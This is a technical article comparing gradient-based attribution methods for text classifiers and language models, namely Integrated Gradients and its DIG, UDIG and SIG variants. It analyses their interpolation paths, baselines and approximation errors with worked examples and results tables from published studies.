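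This is good evidence that points between words can be meaningful to a model, but it doesn't settle the matter for IG. The line ran between two related words, whereas IG's line starts from [PAD], [MASK] or a zero vector. The models were text generators, not fine-tuned classifiers like those in the comparisons of DIG and SIG. Most importantly, only one word in the question changed.

IG changes every word's embedding at once along a straight line, so the points between can have both unnatural embeddings and an unnatural sentence. DIG reduces the first problem by choosing points near real words, but it still changes all the words together, so they may not form a sensible sentence. SIG blends only one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

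SIG moves one word at a time, so a word's score before normalisation depends only on the two ends of the line. Strange blends between them cannot distort the score, as long as the sum is accurate. In the fruit example, the probability of "green" rises in the first half of the line and falls in the second, and the two changes cancel in the word's score. If several words move at once, the rise may be attributed to one word and the fall to another. A poor baseline can still distort SIG's scores, because one end of the line is the sentence with the word replaced by the baseline.

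### What training on [MASK] covers

One could also change the model so that the path stays within its training distribution. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion language model. During training, a random share of the tokens in a text, from none to all, is replaced with [MASK], and the model learns to restore them. To explain an output, they apply IG with the embedding of [MASK] as the baseline, and they write that the integration runs "along a path of states the model was trained on".

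Training covers the two ends of IG's line but not the points between them. In training, each token is either [MASK] or itself, so if the masking share is 0.5, about half of the tokens are masked and the others are intact. At $\alpha = 0.5$ on IG's line, every moving token is halfway between [MASK] and its real embedding, a state that never occurs in training. The [MASK] baseline is still better than a row of zero vectors, because the model has a trained response to [MASK] and none to zero vectors. But Madsen and colleagues themselves call an intervention valid only if training covered, or explicitly regularised for, the altered states that it uses, and the blended embeddings don't meet that standard.

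How much this matters depends on whether the other tokens move along with the one being scored, which their formula doesn't specify. If the others stay in place, the token's exact score is the difference in output between the intact text and the text with that token masked. Both texts are familiar inputs, and the blends between them don't affect the score. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as this same difference, which takes only two forward passes to compute. If all the tokens move together, the unfamiliar blends determine how credit is divided among them.

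A path that stayed within the kinds of input the model saw in training would unmask whole tokens one at a time. The Shapley–Shubik method does this if its baseline is [MASK], and it needs no gradients.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) uses a straight line inside a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-M. The line runs from a chosen layer's activations when [MASK] replaces the whole prompt to its activations for the real prompt. Text that the model has already generated stays fixed, and the sum uses 12 points along the line. As with Steerling-8B, the model can reach both ends with ordinary tokens, but not the blends between them.

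Even so, in 286 logic puzzles that the model solved, the tokens whose scores favoured the right answer over the wrong one belonged to the relevant chain of facts much more often than chance would predict. Aswal and Hudelot describe the scores as an exact decomposition of the prompt's effect. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the total effect, apart from the error in approximating the integral with a sum, but each token's share still depends on the straight-line path.

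### Large gradients near a zero baseline

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of abnormal gradients. The paper applies IG to LLaMA-3.2 1B, a text-generating model, with a zero vector in place of each token as the baseline. In its example, the model predicts "liberal" for a person whom the text connects with Columbia. The plain gradient at the real input singles out "Columbia", but IG gives most of the credit to tokens near the start of the text.

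To find out why, they plotted the size of each token's gradient at several points on the line. At $\alpha \approx 0.01$, where the input is almost zero, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, and they declined roughly exponentially over the rest of the text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first few tokens regardless of content. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern approached that of the plain gradient only towards the end of the line.

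The plots show that the model behaves differently near zero than on real text. They are weaker evidence that the stretch near zero corrupts a word's IG score, partly because attention sinks also affect gradients at real inputs. Liu and colleagues suspect that attention sinks cause the high scores of early tokens in one of their own methods, which uses no points between words. The example also treats "Columbia" as the right answer because it makes sense to a reader, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

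The plots also show the length of the gradient vector, whereas a word's usual IG score adds up signed products. The two can differ completely. Take a word with the embedding (3, 4) and a model whose output is the first entry divided by the length of the vector. Anywhere on the line from zero, the input is $\alpha(3, 4)$ and the output is 0.6. The gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,(0.128,\ -0.096),$$

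so it is 20 times as long at $\alpha = 0.05$ as at the real input. Multiplied by the entries 3 and 4, it gives $0.384/\alpha$ and $-0.384/\alpha$, which sum to zero at every point. The word's usual score is therefore zero, as it should be for an output that stays the same. But Liu and colleagues don't add the entries. They take the length of the vector of entry scores, which in this example is about 1.95 with their grid of 20 points. The four points up to $\alpha = 0.2$ account for 58% of it.

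LLaMA also rescales each token's vector to a standard size at the start of every layer, so part of the growth in its gradients may be harmless in the same way. The example is only approximate, because LLaMA also carries an unscaled copy of the vector forward, and a small constant in the division changes the behaviour very close to zero. Signed totals for each point on the line would show how much of the effect remains, but the plots show only lengths.

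The fault may also lie with the path's starting point rather than the path itself. Any continuous path from a zero baseline has to pass through inputs close to zero. Other baselines can differ greatly in the output they produce. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), which introduces a variant of DIG, reports a model's output for texts made up entirely of [MASK] or entirely of [PAD]. For a single token, both outputs are about 1.4. With 10 tokens, [MASK] gives roughly half the output of [PAD]. From 25 to 100 tokens, the output for [MASK] stays at or below 0.08, close to the near-zero value that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for a baseline, while the output for [PAD] stays at or above 0.69. The choice of baseline therefore changes the total that the scores must add up to, which changing the path can't do. Liu and colleagues use only the zero baseline for IG, so they can't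 separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline.

### Whether the ranking gets worse

The last step of the argument concerns the ranking of the words, which Liu and colleagues tested on a larger scale. They used six models, two each from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a story passage, which requires the wider context, and in IWSLT2017 it is to predict the last word of an English translation of a German text. The researchers removed the top-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and combined the resulting drops in the log-probability of the correct word into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). More negative values mean a better ranking.

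Their comparison of IG with gradient times input isolates the effect of the line unusually well. With a zero baseline, both methods multiply the token's embedding by a gradient and take the length of the result. The only difference is that IG averages the gradient over 20 points from $\alpha = 0.05$ to 1, while gradient times input uses only the gradient at the real text. Each cell below gives IG's value first. Removed tokens became zero vectors in the columns marked "zeros" and a filler token in those marked "padding".

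| Model | LAMBADA, zeros | Translation, zeros | LAMBADA, padding | Translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.19 / −1.28 | −1.04 / −1.04 | −1.36 / −1.61 | −1.27 / −1.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.69 / −1.12 | −0.61 / −0.77 | −0.77 / −1.32 | −0.70 / −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 / −1.72 | −1.36 / −1.35 | −2.06 / −2.06 | −2.08 / −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 / −1.39 | −1.12 / −1.11 | −1.80 / −1.81 | −1.80 / −1.80 |
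| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 / −1.56 | −0.87 / −1.36 | −0.81 / −0.80 | −1.02 / −1.03 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 / −1.70 | −1.34 / −1.17 | −0.51 / −0.51 | −0.42 / −0.43 |

The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.03. On LLaMA, the averaged gradient is worse in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the other. IG still does much better there than a random choice of tokens, which scores −0.23 for the 3B model on LAMBADA with zeros. On Qwen, the two methods are practically tied, so the points between words make almost no difference.

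Gemma's results depend on the filler. With zeros, IG is far behind on the 1B model but clearly ahead on the 4B model's translations, where it also beats the best of Liu and colleagues' new methods by 0.145 (95% confidence interval 0.112 to 0.178). They suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention may be responsible. With padding, IG's losses and its win all disappear. This may be partly because the padding test separates methods poorly on the 1B model, where random removal already scores −0.63 and −0.85.

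The new methods, called Scopes, also use gradients only at the real input. With zeros, the best Scope significantly beat the better of IG and gradient times input in ten of the twelve settings. It lost in one setting, on Gemma, and the result for Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation was inconclusive. With padding, a Scope was best or tied for best in all twelve. Liu and colleagues conclude that IG performs poorly for large language models and that integration makes attributions worse in the settings they studied, while taking about 20 times as much computation. IG clearly takes more computation, but the Qwen results don't support the claim about quality. IG and gradient times input both beat the simplest Scope, the length of the plain gradient, in all eight Qwen comparisons, which suggests that the advantage comes from multiplying by the embedding and not from the path.

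Other comparisons favour IG's straight path. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language and vision-language models through their most influential tokens, uses IG because it gave the most reliable attributions among the gradient methods tested. IG also beat gradient times input in most settings on the BERT-type sentiment classifiers. The path runs between words in those classifiers just as it does in LLaMA, so distance from real words cannot by itself explain why the ranking gets worse in LLaMA and better in the classifiers.

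## Discretized integrated gradients: a path through nearby words

DIG keeps the two ends of IG's path and still moves all the words together, but each word passes close to other words. Sanyal and Ren build the path backwards, starting from the word being explained. They look for a nearby vocabulary word that lies roughly towards the baseline, place a point next to it, and repeat the search from there. Once they have enough points, they add the baseline, [PAD], and reverse the order for the calculation.

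The search depends only on the table of word embeddings, not on the rest of the sentence or the model's output, so the path for the word "good" is the same in every text. Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that the points should also reflect the meaning of the altered sentence, which their method does not strongly enforce.

### The search for an anchor word

Before explaining any text, Sanyal and Ren find the $K$ nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary. They tell users of their code to repeat this step for each model and dataset, since each fine-tuned classifier has its own embeddings. Their main results for DistilBERT use $K = 500$, about one-sixtieth of the vocabulary.

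The first step of the search, AnchorSearch, picks one of these neighbours as the anchor word. Because Sanyal and Ren want a monotone path, the ideal anchor would lie between the word and the baseline in all 768 entries. Such a word is unlikely to exist. If each entry of a neighbour had an independent, even chance of falling in the permitted range, all 768 would do so with probability $2^{-768}$. The search therefore looks for a word that comes close, and Sanyal and Ren offer two rules for choosing it.

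Let $w$ be the embedding of the word, $w'$ that of the baseline and $a$ that of a candidate neighbour. The MaxCount rule counts the entries in which $a_j$ lies between $w'_j$ and $w_j$, and picks the neighbour with the highest count. The Greedy rule first alters every neighbour so that all its entries lie in this range, and then picks the one that changed the least.

### How Monotonize alters the anchor

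The alteration is a separate step called Monotonize. Let $u$ be the point from which the current step sets out, which is $w$ itself at the start, and let $m$ be the number of points on the path. The new point $c$ has the entries

$$c_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j \text{ lies between } w'_j \text{ and } u_j, \\ u_j - \frac{1}{m}(u_j - w'_j) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each entry that fits keeps the anchor's value, and any other entry is set to the value $1/m$ of the way from $u_j$ to the baseline.

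For example, suppose a word has the two-entry embedding $w = (1.0, 0.8)$ and three neighbours. Let the baseline be $(0, 0)$ and let $m = 4$.

| Candidate | Entries that fit | Altered point | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.9) | 1 | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.30 |
| (1.05, 0.85) | 0 | (0.75, 0.6) | 0.39 |
| (0.6, −0.1) | 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.70 |

Greedy picks the first candidate. Its first entry, 0.7, stays because it is between 0 and 1.0. Its second, 0.9, is above 0.8, so Monotonize replaces it with $0.8 - 0.8/4 = 0.6$. The new point is $(0.7, 0.6)$, at a distance of 0.3 from the anchor. MaxCount scores the first and third candidates equally because it doesn't measure how far the entries that don't fit will have to move. Exact ties are rarer with 768 entries, but the count still doesn't account for distance.

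So the model receives the anchor word unchanged only if all its entries happen to fit. Otherwise it receives an altered word, with some entries from the anchor and the rest from a formula. Sanyal and Ren write that they perturb the anchor "optimally", which overstates the result, because the formula can move an entry farther than necessary. In the example, the nearest permitted value for the second entry was 0.8, only 0.1 away from the anchor's. The third candidate is a worse case, because its second entry was just below the baseline's 0 and the formula moves it to 0.6, most of the way to the other end. The extra movement has some use, though. If Monotonize moved each entry only to the nearest permitted value, an entry whose anchors always overshot in the same direction would never leave its starting value.

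### From anchor to anchor

After the first point, the procedure repeats, but Sanyal and Ren are ambiguous about what carries over. In one sentence the anchor "becomes the new $w$ for the next iteration"; in another, the later steps use both the previous anchor and the previous altered point. Their printed pseudocode doesn't resolve this because it never updates the word inside the loop, so following it literally would produce the same point $m$ times.

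The choice determines whether the path is monotone. Suppose the next anchor in the example is $(0.5, 0.85)$. If the step starts from the old anchor, $(0.7, 0.9)$, both entries of the new anchor fit and stay as they are. But the path had already reached 0.6 in the second entry, so it goes back up to 0.85, above the original word's 0.8. If the step starts from the altered point, $(0.7, 0.6)$, the value 0.85 doesn't fit, and Monotonize replaces it with $0.6 - 0.6/4 = 0.45$.

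| | From the anchor | From the altered point |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the second step | (0.7, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.6) |
| New point | (0.5, 0.85) | (0.5, 0.45) |
| Distance from the new anchor | 0 | 0.40 |
| Second entry, from baseline to word | 0, 0.85, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0.45, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Monotone | No | Yes |

The two sentences can be reconciled. Only vocabulary words have a list of neighbours, so the search has to continue from the anchor, but Monotonize can still measure from the altered point. Sanyal and Ren probably intended this, since their points satisfy the constraint they impose only if Monotonize works this way. The "zigzag" path they describe alongside their code fits either version. A user can check any path by testing whether an entry ever reverses direction.

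The table also shows that DIG's two aims, staying close to words and keeping the path monotone, conflict. The path passes exactly through a word when it breaks the monotonicity rule, but ends up 0.40 away when it obeys the rule. DIG therefore gives up some closeness to words for a rule that, as the discussion of monotone paths explained, a sum with signed steps doesn't need.

### Word-approximation error

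Sanyal and Ren compute WAE, their measure of closeness to words, separately for each word. If $w^k$ is the $k$th point on the path of word $w$, and $V$ is the set of all vocabulary embeddings, then

$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \min_{v \in V} \mathrm{dist}(w^k, v),$$

and the WAE of a sentence is the average over its words. The minimum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the nearest word need not be the anchor. The point $(0.7, 0.6)$ in the example contributes at most 0.3, and less if some other word is closer.

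For DistilBERT on SST2, WAE falls from 0.344 on IG's straight line to 0.227 with MaxCount. Over all nine settings, MaxCount reduces WAE by 33% to 43% and Greedy by 5% to 33%. More than half of the original distance therefore remains in every case, as one would expect of altered words. The values aren't comparable between models because embeddings differ in scale. IG's WAE on SST2, for example, is 0.669 for RoBERTa and 0.302 for BERT.

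MaxCount has the lower WAE in all nine settings, which is odd because Greedy is the rule that minimises the distance between the anchor and its altered version. Sanyal and Ren even cite that closeness as a possible reason for Greedy's better scores on average. But Greedy minimises the distance only one step at a time, and an easy first step can lead to a region where later steps are harder.

WAE also weights every point equally, regardless of how much of the path it represents. A path could have 29 points near the original word and then reach the baseline in a single large step. Its WAE would be very low, even though most of the change from baseline to word would occur in that step.

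### The final sum

With the points in order from baseline to text, DIG computes the score of entry $j$ of word $i$ as

$$\mathrm{DIG}_{ij}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_{ij}} \big( x_{ij}^{k+1} - x_{ij}^{k} \big).$$

Here $x^1$ is the baseline, $x^m$ is the real text, and $x^k$ has every word at its own $k$th point. As in IG, a word's score is the sum over its entries. Sanyal and Ren print $m$ as the sum's upper limit, which would require a point beyond the text. The code in tint, the package that contains Enguehard's version of DIG, adds this last term but sets its step to zero, so its result matches the formula above. The code takes a finished path as input and doesn't check whether the path is monotone.

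Each gradient in this sum is taken at the start of a step, so the sum includes the gradient at the baseline but not the one at the real text. The IG formula in the first section does the reverse. The difference is negligible when the steps are short, but DIG's steps can be long.

Along the monotone path from the example, the function $F = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two entries of the word's embedding, rises from 0 to 0.8. Only one word moves, so its exact score is 0.8 on any path.

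| Step | Gradient at its start | Movement | Contribution | True change in $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.45) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.45) | 0 | 0.225 |
| (0.5, 0.45) to (0.7, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.15) | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| (0.7, 0.6) to (1.0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.320 | 0.380 |

The computed score is 0.485, so Delta is −0.315. The long first step accounts for more than two thirds of this shortfall. Delta would be −0.267 with three equal steps along the straight line, and −0.435 on the path that reverses direction.

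### Why more steps make the error larger

In IG, $m$ only sets how densely one samples a fixed line, but in DIG it also changes the path. A larger $m$ adds anchors and, because Monotonize moves an entry by $1/m$ of the distance, changes where it puts the altered entries. Sanyal and Ren measured the effect of changing $m$ with DistilBERT on SST2, using MaxCount for DIG.

| Points | Error of IG | Error of DIG |
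|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

They attribute the rise to the length of the path, because every additional anchor adds a detour and a longer path is harder to approximate. If the paths are monotone, this can explain only part of the rise. Each entry on a monotone path travels exactly the distance between its baseline value and its final value, however many points there are. Such a path can become longer only by turning more corners, with different entries moving at different times. If entries do reverse direction, the total distance they travel has no such limit.

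The leap at the baseline end probably contributes as well. Nothing in the search ensures that the last anchor is near the baseline, which Sanyal and Ren simply add as the final point. Suppose that the steps set out from the altered points, and that one entry never fits and needs altering every time. At each of the $m - 2$ intermediate points it covers $1/m$ of the distance that remains, so the share left for the leap is

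$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{m-2}.$$

This is 43% for 10 points, 39% for 30 and 37% for 300, and it never falls below $1/e$, or about 37%. Adding points divides the rest of the path more finely but barely shortens the leap, for which the sum uses only the gradient at a text made up entirely of [PAD]. Entries that take their values from anchors may get closer to the baseline or stay farther away. The leap can explain why DIG's error doesn't shrink towards zero, but not why it grows. Sanyal and Ren don't report the lengths of their paths or the sizes of the individual steps, which would show how much each cause matters.

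### Up-sampling

Their remedy is to keep the same path and insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. One round turns 30 points into 59, and further rounds give 117 and 233. The midpoints lie on the segments that already connect the points, so this does refine the path, and a monotone path stays monotone. In the example with $F = x_1 x_2$, one round halves Delta from −0.315 to −0.158.

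| Rounds of up-sampling | Points | Error | WAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4.9% | 0.227 |
| 1 | 59 | 3.7% | 0.230 |
| 2 | 117 | 2.8% | 0.232 |
| 3 | 233 | 1.9% | 0.233 |

The error on DistilBERT falls by a quarter to a third per round. With a smooth function and short enough steps, it should fall by about half each round, so the steps are probably still too long to capture how the gradient changes along the path. DIG also needs more points than IG for the same accuracy. Its error is 1.9% with 233 points, while IG's is 1.2% with 100. The more accurate sums had slightly worse log-odds, which suggests that the coarse approximation isn't what limits the quality of DIG's explanations.

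Sanyal and Ren take the nearly constant WAE as a sign that up-sampling keeps the points close to words. But after three rounds, each original step contains only seven new points out of 233. Even if all seven points on a long leap were far from any word, this average would barely change.

### Neighbourhood size and cost

The error also depends on the number of neighbours, $K$. With 30 points and no up-sampling, the error was 21.4% for $K = 10$, 12.2% for 30, 14.2% for 100, 10.6% for 200, 8.5% for 300 and 4.9% for 500. Sanyal and Ren accepted an average error of at most 5% when choosing their settings, and only $K = 500$ met that limit. WAE shows no steady trend until it drops at $K = 500$, and log-odds shows none. Having more candidate anchors may let the path get closer to the baseline before the leap, but few words have 500 close neighbours, so some candidates are nearby only in a loose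 sense.

For a text of $n$ words, the search takes on the order of $nmK$ comparisons between a candidate and the current point. A 25-word sentence with 30 points and 500 neighbours needs about 375,000 comparisons, in addition to the gradients that IG also needs. A computer can process the words and the candidates in parallel, but it has to find the points one after another because each search starts where the previous one ended. Sanyal and Ren consider this serial loop the bottleneck and leave removing it to future work.

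One could avoid most of the computation by storing the paths. For given settings, a path depends only on the word and the baseline, so one could compute it once for each of BERT's roughly 30,000 vocabulary entries. At 30 points per path and four bytes per number, the paths would take up about 2.8 gigabytes.

### UDIG: anchors near the straight line

In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Swarnava Sinha Roy and Ayan Kundu of Wells Fargo object to the way DIG's path can wander. Its points may lie far from both the word and the baseline, they may bunch together, and they may even break the monotone rule. Their variant, UDIG, ties the search to IG's straight line instead of to the previous anchor:

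1. Place evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the word.
2. Find the $k$ vocabulary words nearest to each of these points.
3. Choose one of them as the anchor, with either the Greedy or the MaxCount rule.
4. Alter the anchor with Monotonize, and compute the scores with the same kind of sum as in DIG.

In the two-dimensional example with $m = 4$, the searches would centre on $(0.75, 0.6)$, $(0.5, 0.4)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$ whichever anchors were chosen, so a bad choice at one point can't affect the later searches. UDIG also replaces the [PAD] baseline with [MASK] and finally divides the word scores by their overall size, which leaves their order unchanged.

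Searching at evenly spaced points doesn't guarantee evenly spaced anchors. By the rough estimate in the previous section, the middle of the line is far from every word, so there may be no suitable anchor nearby. Sinha Roy and Kundu report no WAE, so it remains unclear whether UDIG's points are closer to words than those of DIG, or even IG. Their definition of monotone also compares each anchor only with the two ends of the line, which isn't enough to keep the points in order. For example, $(0.3, 0.5)$ and $(0.6, 0.3)$ both lie between $(0, 0)$ and $(1.0, 0.8)$, but the second entry falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

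UDIG is also slower. It can't use DIG's list of neighbours, because its searches start from points that aren't words. On Rotten Tomatoes with 30 steps, DIG took twice as long as IG, and UDIG took six times as long as IG. With 10 steps, UDIG took as long as DIG did with 30. Sinha Roy and Kundu use one round of up-sampling, which nearly doubles the number of gradients. If they applied it to DIG too, that could account for all of DIG's extra time.

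### The conflicting figures for Delta

Sinha Roy and Kundu compare the median Delta of the two methods, in per cent, as evidence that UDIG's path is better behaved. They use the three sets of film reviews and SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. For each SQuAD question, BERT predicts where the answer starts and ends in the passage.

| Dataset and model | DIG | UDIG |
|---|---|---|
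| SST2, DistilBERT | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| SST2, BERT | 43.6 | 25.9 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 30.5 | 20.1 |
| IMDB, BERT | 110.4 | 15.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 71.8 | 26.0 |
| SQuAD, BERT, start of answer | 36.9 | 18.8 |
| SQuAD, BERT, end of answer | 38.4 | 20.0 |

UDIG has the smaller error in every row, by a wide margin for BERT. But its errors are still three to six times the 5% that Sanyal and Ren allowed.

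The change of baseline may explain part of the improvement. If the percentage is relative to the difference in output between text and baseline, a baseline with a higher output gives a larger percentage for the same error. For 25 tokens, the output is 0.80 with [PAD] and 0.05 with [MASK]. Suppose the output for a text is 3 and the sum misses its target by 0.5. The error is then 23% with [PAD] and 17% with [MASK], a drop of about a quarter even though the path is no better. The drop in the first row of the table is about as large. A fair test of the path would use the same baseline for DIG and UDIG.

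The first row also contradicts the original paper. For DIG on DistilBERT and SST2, Sanyal and Ren report an average error of 4.9%, or 3.7% after one round of up-sampling, while Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median of 33.0%. The two papers seem to have used the same settings, because the log-odds in the newer paper, −1.229, is identical to Sanyal and Ren's after one round.

The difference between an average and a median can't explain the gap. If all errors count as positive, at least half of them are at or above the median, so the average must be at least half the median, which here is 16.5%. Sanyal and Ren may have averaged signed errors, so that sums that were too high offset those that were too low, or the two papers may have divided by different quantities. Neither paper gives the formula behind its percentages. The 5% limit in one paper therefore doesn't apply to the figures in the other,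 and DIG's typical error on a single sentence could be several times what the original average suggests.

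## Sequential integrated gradients: one word at a time

Like IG, DIG changes every word in the sentence at once. Enguehard objects that the points, taken together, may form a sentence whose meaning is unclear or very different from the original's.

SIG therefore keeps every word fixed except the one it is scoring. To score "good" in "the film was not good", it starts from "the film was not [MASK]" and moves the [MASK] embedding to the embedding of "good". To score "not", it starts from "the film was [MASK] good".

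### A separate baseline for each word

Let $\bar{x}^i$ be the sentence $x$ with word $i$ replaced by the embedding of [MASK] and every other word intact. SIG scores entry $j$ of word $i$ with the IG formula, but along the line from $\bar{x}^i$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}} \, d\alpha .$$

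A sentence of $N$ words has $N$ such lines, which start at different points and all end at the same one. Enguehard prefers [MASK] to [PAD] because the model has learned to treat [MASK] as a stand-in for any word, whereas an untrained [PAD] embedding might lie close to a particular word.

The last step adds up each word's entries and normalises the result:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_i(x) = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)}{\lVert \mathrm{SIG} \rVert} .$$

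The paper doesn't specify whether the norm runs over the $N$ word scores or over all the entries. Either way, the norm is one positive number per sentence, so dividing by it changes neither the ranking of the words nor the signs of their scores. But it removes the scale, so a sentence in which one word moves the output by 0.8 can end up with the same scores as a sentence in which one word moves it by 0.01.

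*Source code for tint.attr.seq_ig*, the published implementation, leaves out the last step. It returns one unnormalised score per entry, and the user has to combine them. If the user supplies no baseline, it uses zeros instead of [MASK].

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also calls its method SIG and also tests it on SST2 and IMDB, but that method moves all the words at the same time. In its strictest form, it did worse than IG in three of four text settings.

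### The word score is an occlusion score

Enguehard states that SIG satisfies completeness for each word separately:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i) .$$

The right-hand side is the model's output for the sentence minus its output for the sentence with word $i$ masked. This difference is the word's score under occlusion, an older and simpler method. So if the integral is exact, a word's SIG score before normalisation equals its occlusion score. Approximating the integral along the path from [MASK] to the word adds only numerical error. As the discussion of paths showed, using a DIG-style path would not change the exact score.

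One can therefore compute SIG's word scores without gradients. Suppose a classifier gives "the film was not good" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The outputs below are invented. The norm is the Euclidean length of the five word scores.

| Masked word | Output | Score before normalisation | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| was | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
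| not | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| good | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The identity is derived from the paper's equation and is not a published result, though two papers come close to it. *Best of both worlds* (2021), which explains image classifiers through human-understandable concepts, chooses a baseline that removes one concept from the model's internal representation. It then uses completeness to equate the summed IG scores with the resulting change in output, and compares one version of this baseline to occlusion. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, look for the amino acids that most affect a predicted property of a protein. They consider occlusion effective but too slow at scale, so they use a single step of IG from [MASK], which they describe as a first-order approximation of occlusion. In their tests, it performed nearly as well.

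With a single step, taken at the real input, IG and SIG are the same method. Both multiply the gradient for the intact sentence by the difference between the word and [MASK]. With more steps they differ, because only SIG keeps the other words intact at its intermediate points. As the number of steps grows, SIG approaches occlusion, while IG approaches a different division of credit among the words.

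Other researchers treat SIG and occlusion as unrelated. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for text generators, lists them as two separate baselines. If two such baselines rank words differently, the cause must be a difference in implementation, such as the replacement token, the output, or the way the entries are combined.

The identity also means that SIG's exact word scores depend only on the two texts at the ends of the line, and the masked one can differ sharply in meaning from the original: "the film was [MASK] good" reads as praise, which is why "not" scores so high. This weakens Enguehard's inference from SIG's good results that interpolated sentences should stay close to the original in meaning. The main difference between the methods is that SIG measures the effect of masking one word, while IG takes the effect of masking all the words and divides it among them.

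He also argues that SIG resembles the way these models learn, by filling in randomly masked words. They do learn this way in their first stage of training, but the classifiers in his tests were then fine-tuned. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that fine-tuned models don't normally support masking and have probably lost the ability to handle the mask token. To fix this, they mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each batch during fine-tuning. In the resulting models, scores based on masking were generally more faithful than scores based on gradients.

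### Where the identity stops

The identity applies to a word's total, not to its individual entries, whose scores still depend on the path.

The identity also fails for word scores that use the length of the vector of entries instead of their sum. If $a$ and $b$ in $F = ab$ are two entries of one word, the word's occlusion score is 1, but the length is 0.71 on the straight path and 0.75 on the curved path with $b = t^2$. The length also can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the output. The SIG code lets the user choose how to combine the entries. It also has an option to leave out the factor $x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij}$, which breaks the identity too.

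A coarse sum is the third exception. The worked example in the first section used the model $F = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, with "good" at 1.5 and "film" at 0.5. Masking "good" lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, so its exact score is 0.5. With "film" held at 0.5, the gradient for "good" is 1 on the first third of its path and 0 on the rest. A Riemann sum that takes the gradient at the end of each step gives these scores:

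| Steps | Computed score of "good" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.48 |
| Exact integral | 0.50 |

Errors of this size can change a ranking. If a third word added 0.4 to the output whenever it was present, it would rank above "good" with five steps and below it with ten.

The placement of the points matters as well as their number. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) puts each point in the middle of its step, because for smooth functions the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation. Enguehard describes his sum as a Riemann sum, but his code defaults to Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 steps, which spaces and weights the points unevenly and is usually even more accurate. For a smooth model like BERT, 50 such points should bring the total very close to the occlusion score.

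### Credit counted twice and credit that disappears

SIG shares the weaknesses of occlusion. The two toy functions from the discussion of paths are the clearest examples, and the saturating model of "good film" is a milder one.

| Function | True change | IG scores | SIG scores before normalisation | Sum for SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $a + b - ab$ | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
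| "good film" | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |

The first row shows double counting. "Not bad" is praise only when both words are present, so removing either one removes the whole effect, and each word gets full credit for it. The second row shows redundant words getting no credit. If a review contains both "superb" and "flawless" and either one is removed, the prediction stays positive because of the other, so both score zero.

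Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, trace both effects to a single rule. They split a model's output into the independent effect of each input and the interaction effect of each group of inputs. For two words, the interaction is

$$J = F(\text{both}) - F(\text{only } a) - F(\text{only } b) + F(\text{neither}) .$$

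Occlusion scores each word by its independent effect plus the full value of every interaction it takes part in. In $ab$, the words have no independent effects and an interaction of 1, so occlusion gives each word a score of 1, counting the interaction twice. In $a + b - ab$, each word has an independent effect of 1 and the interaction is −1, so each word scores 0.

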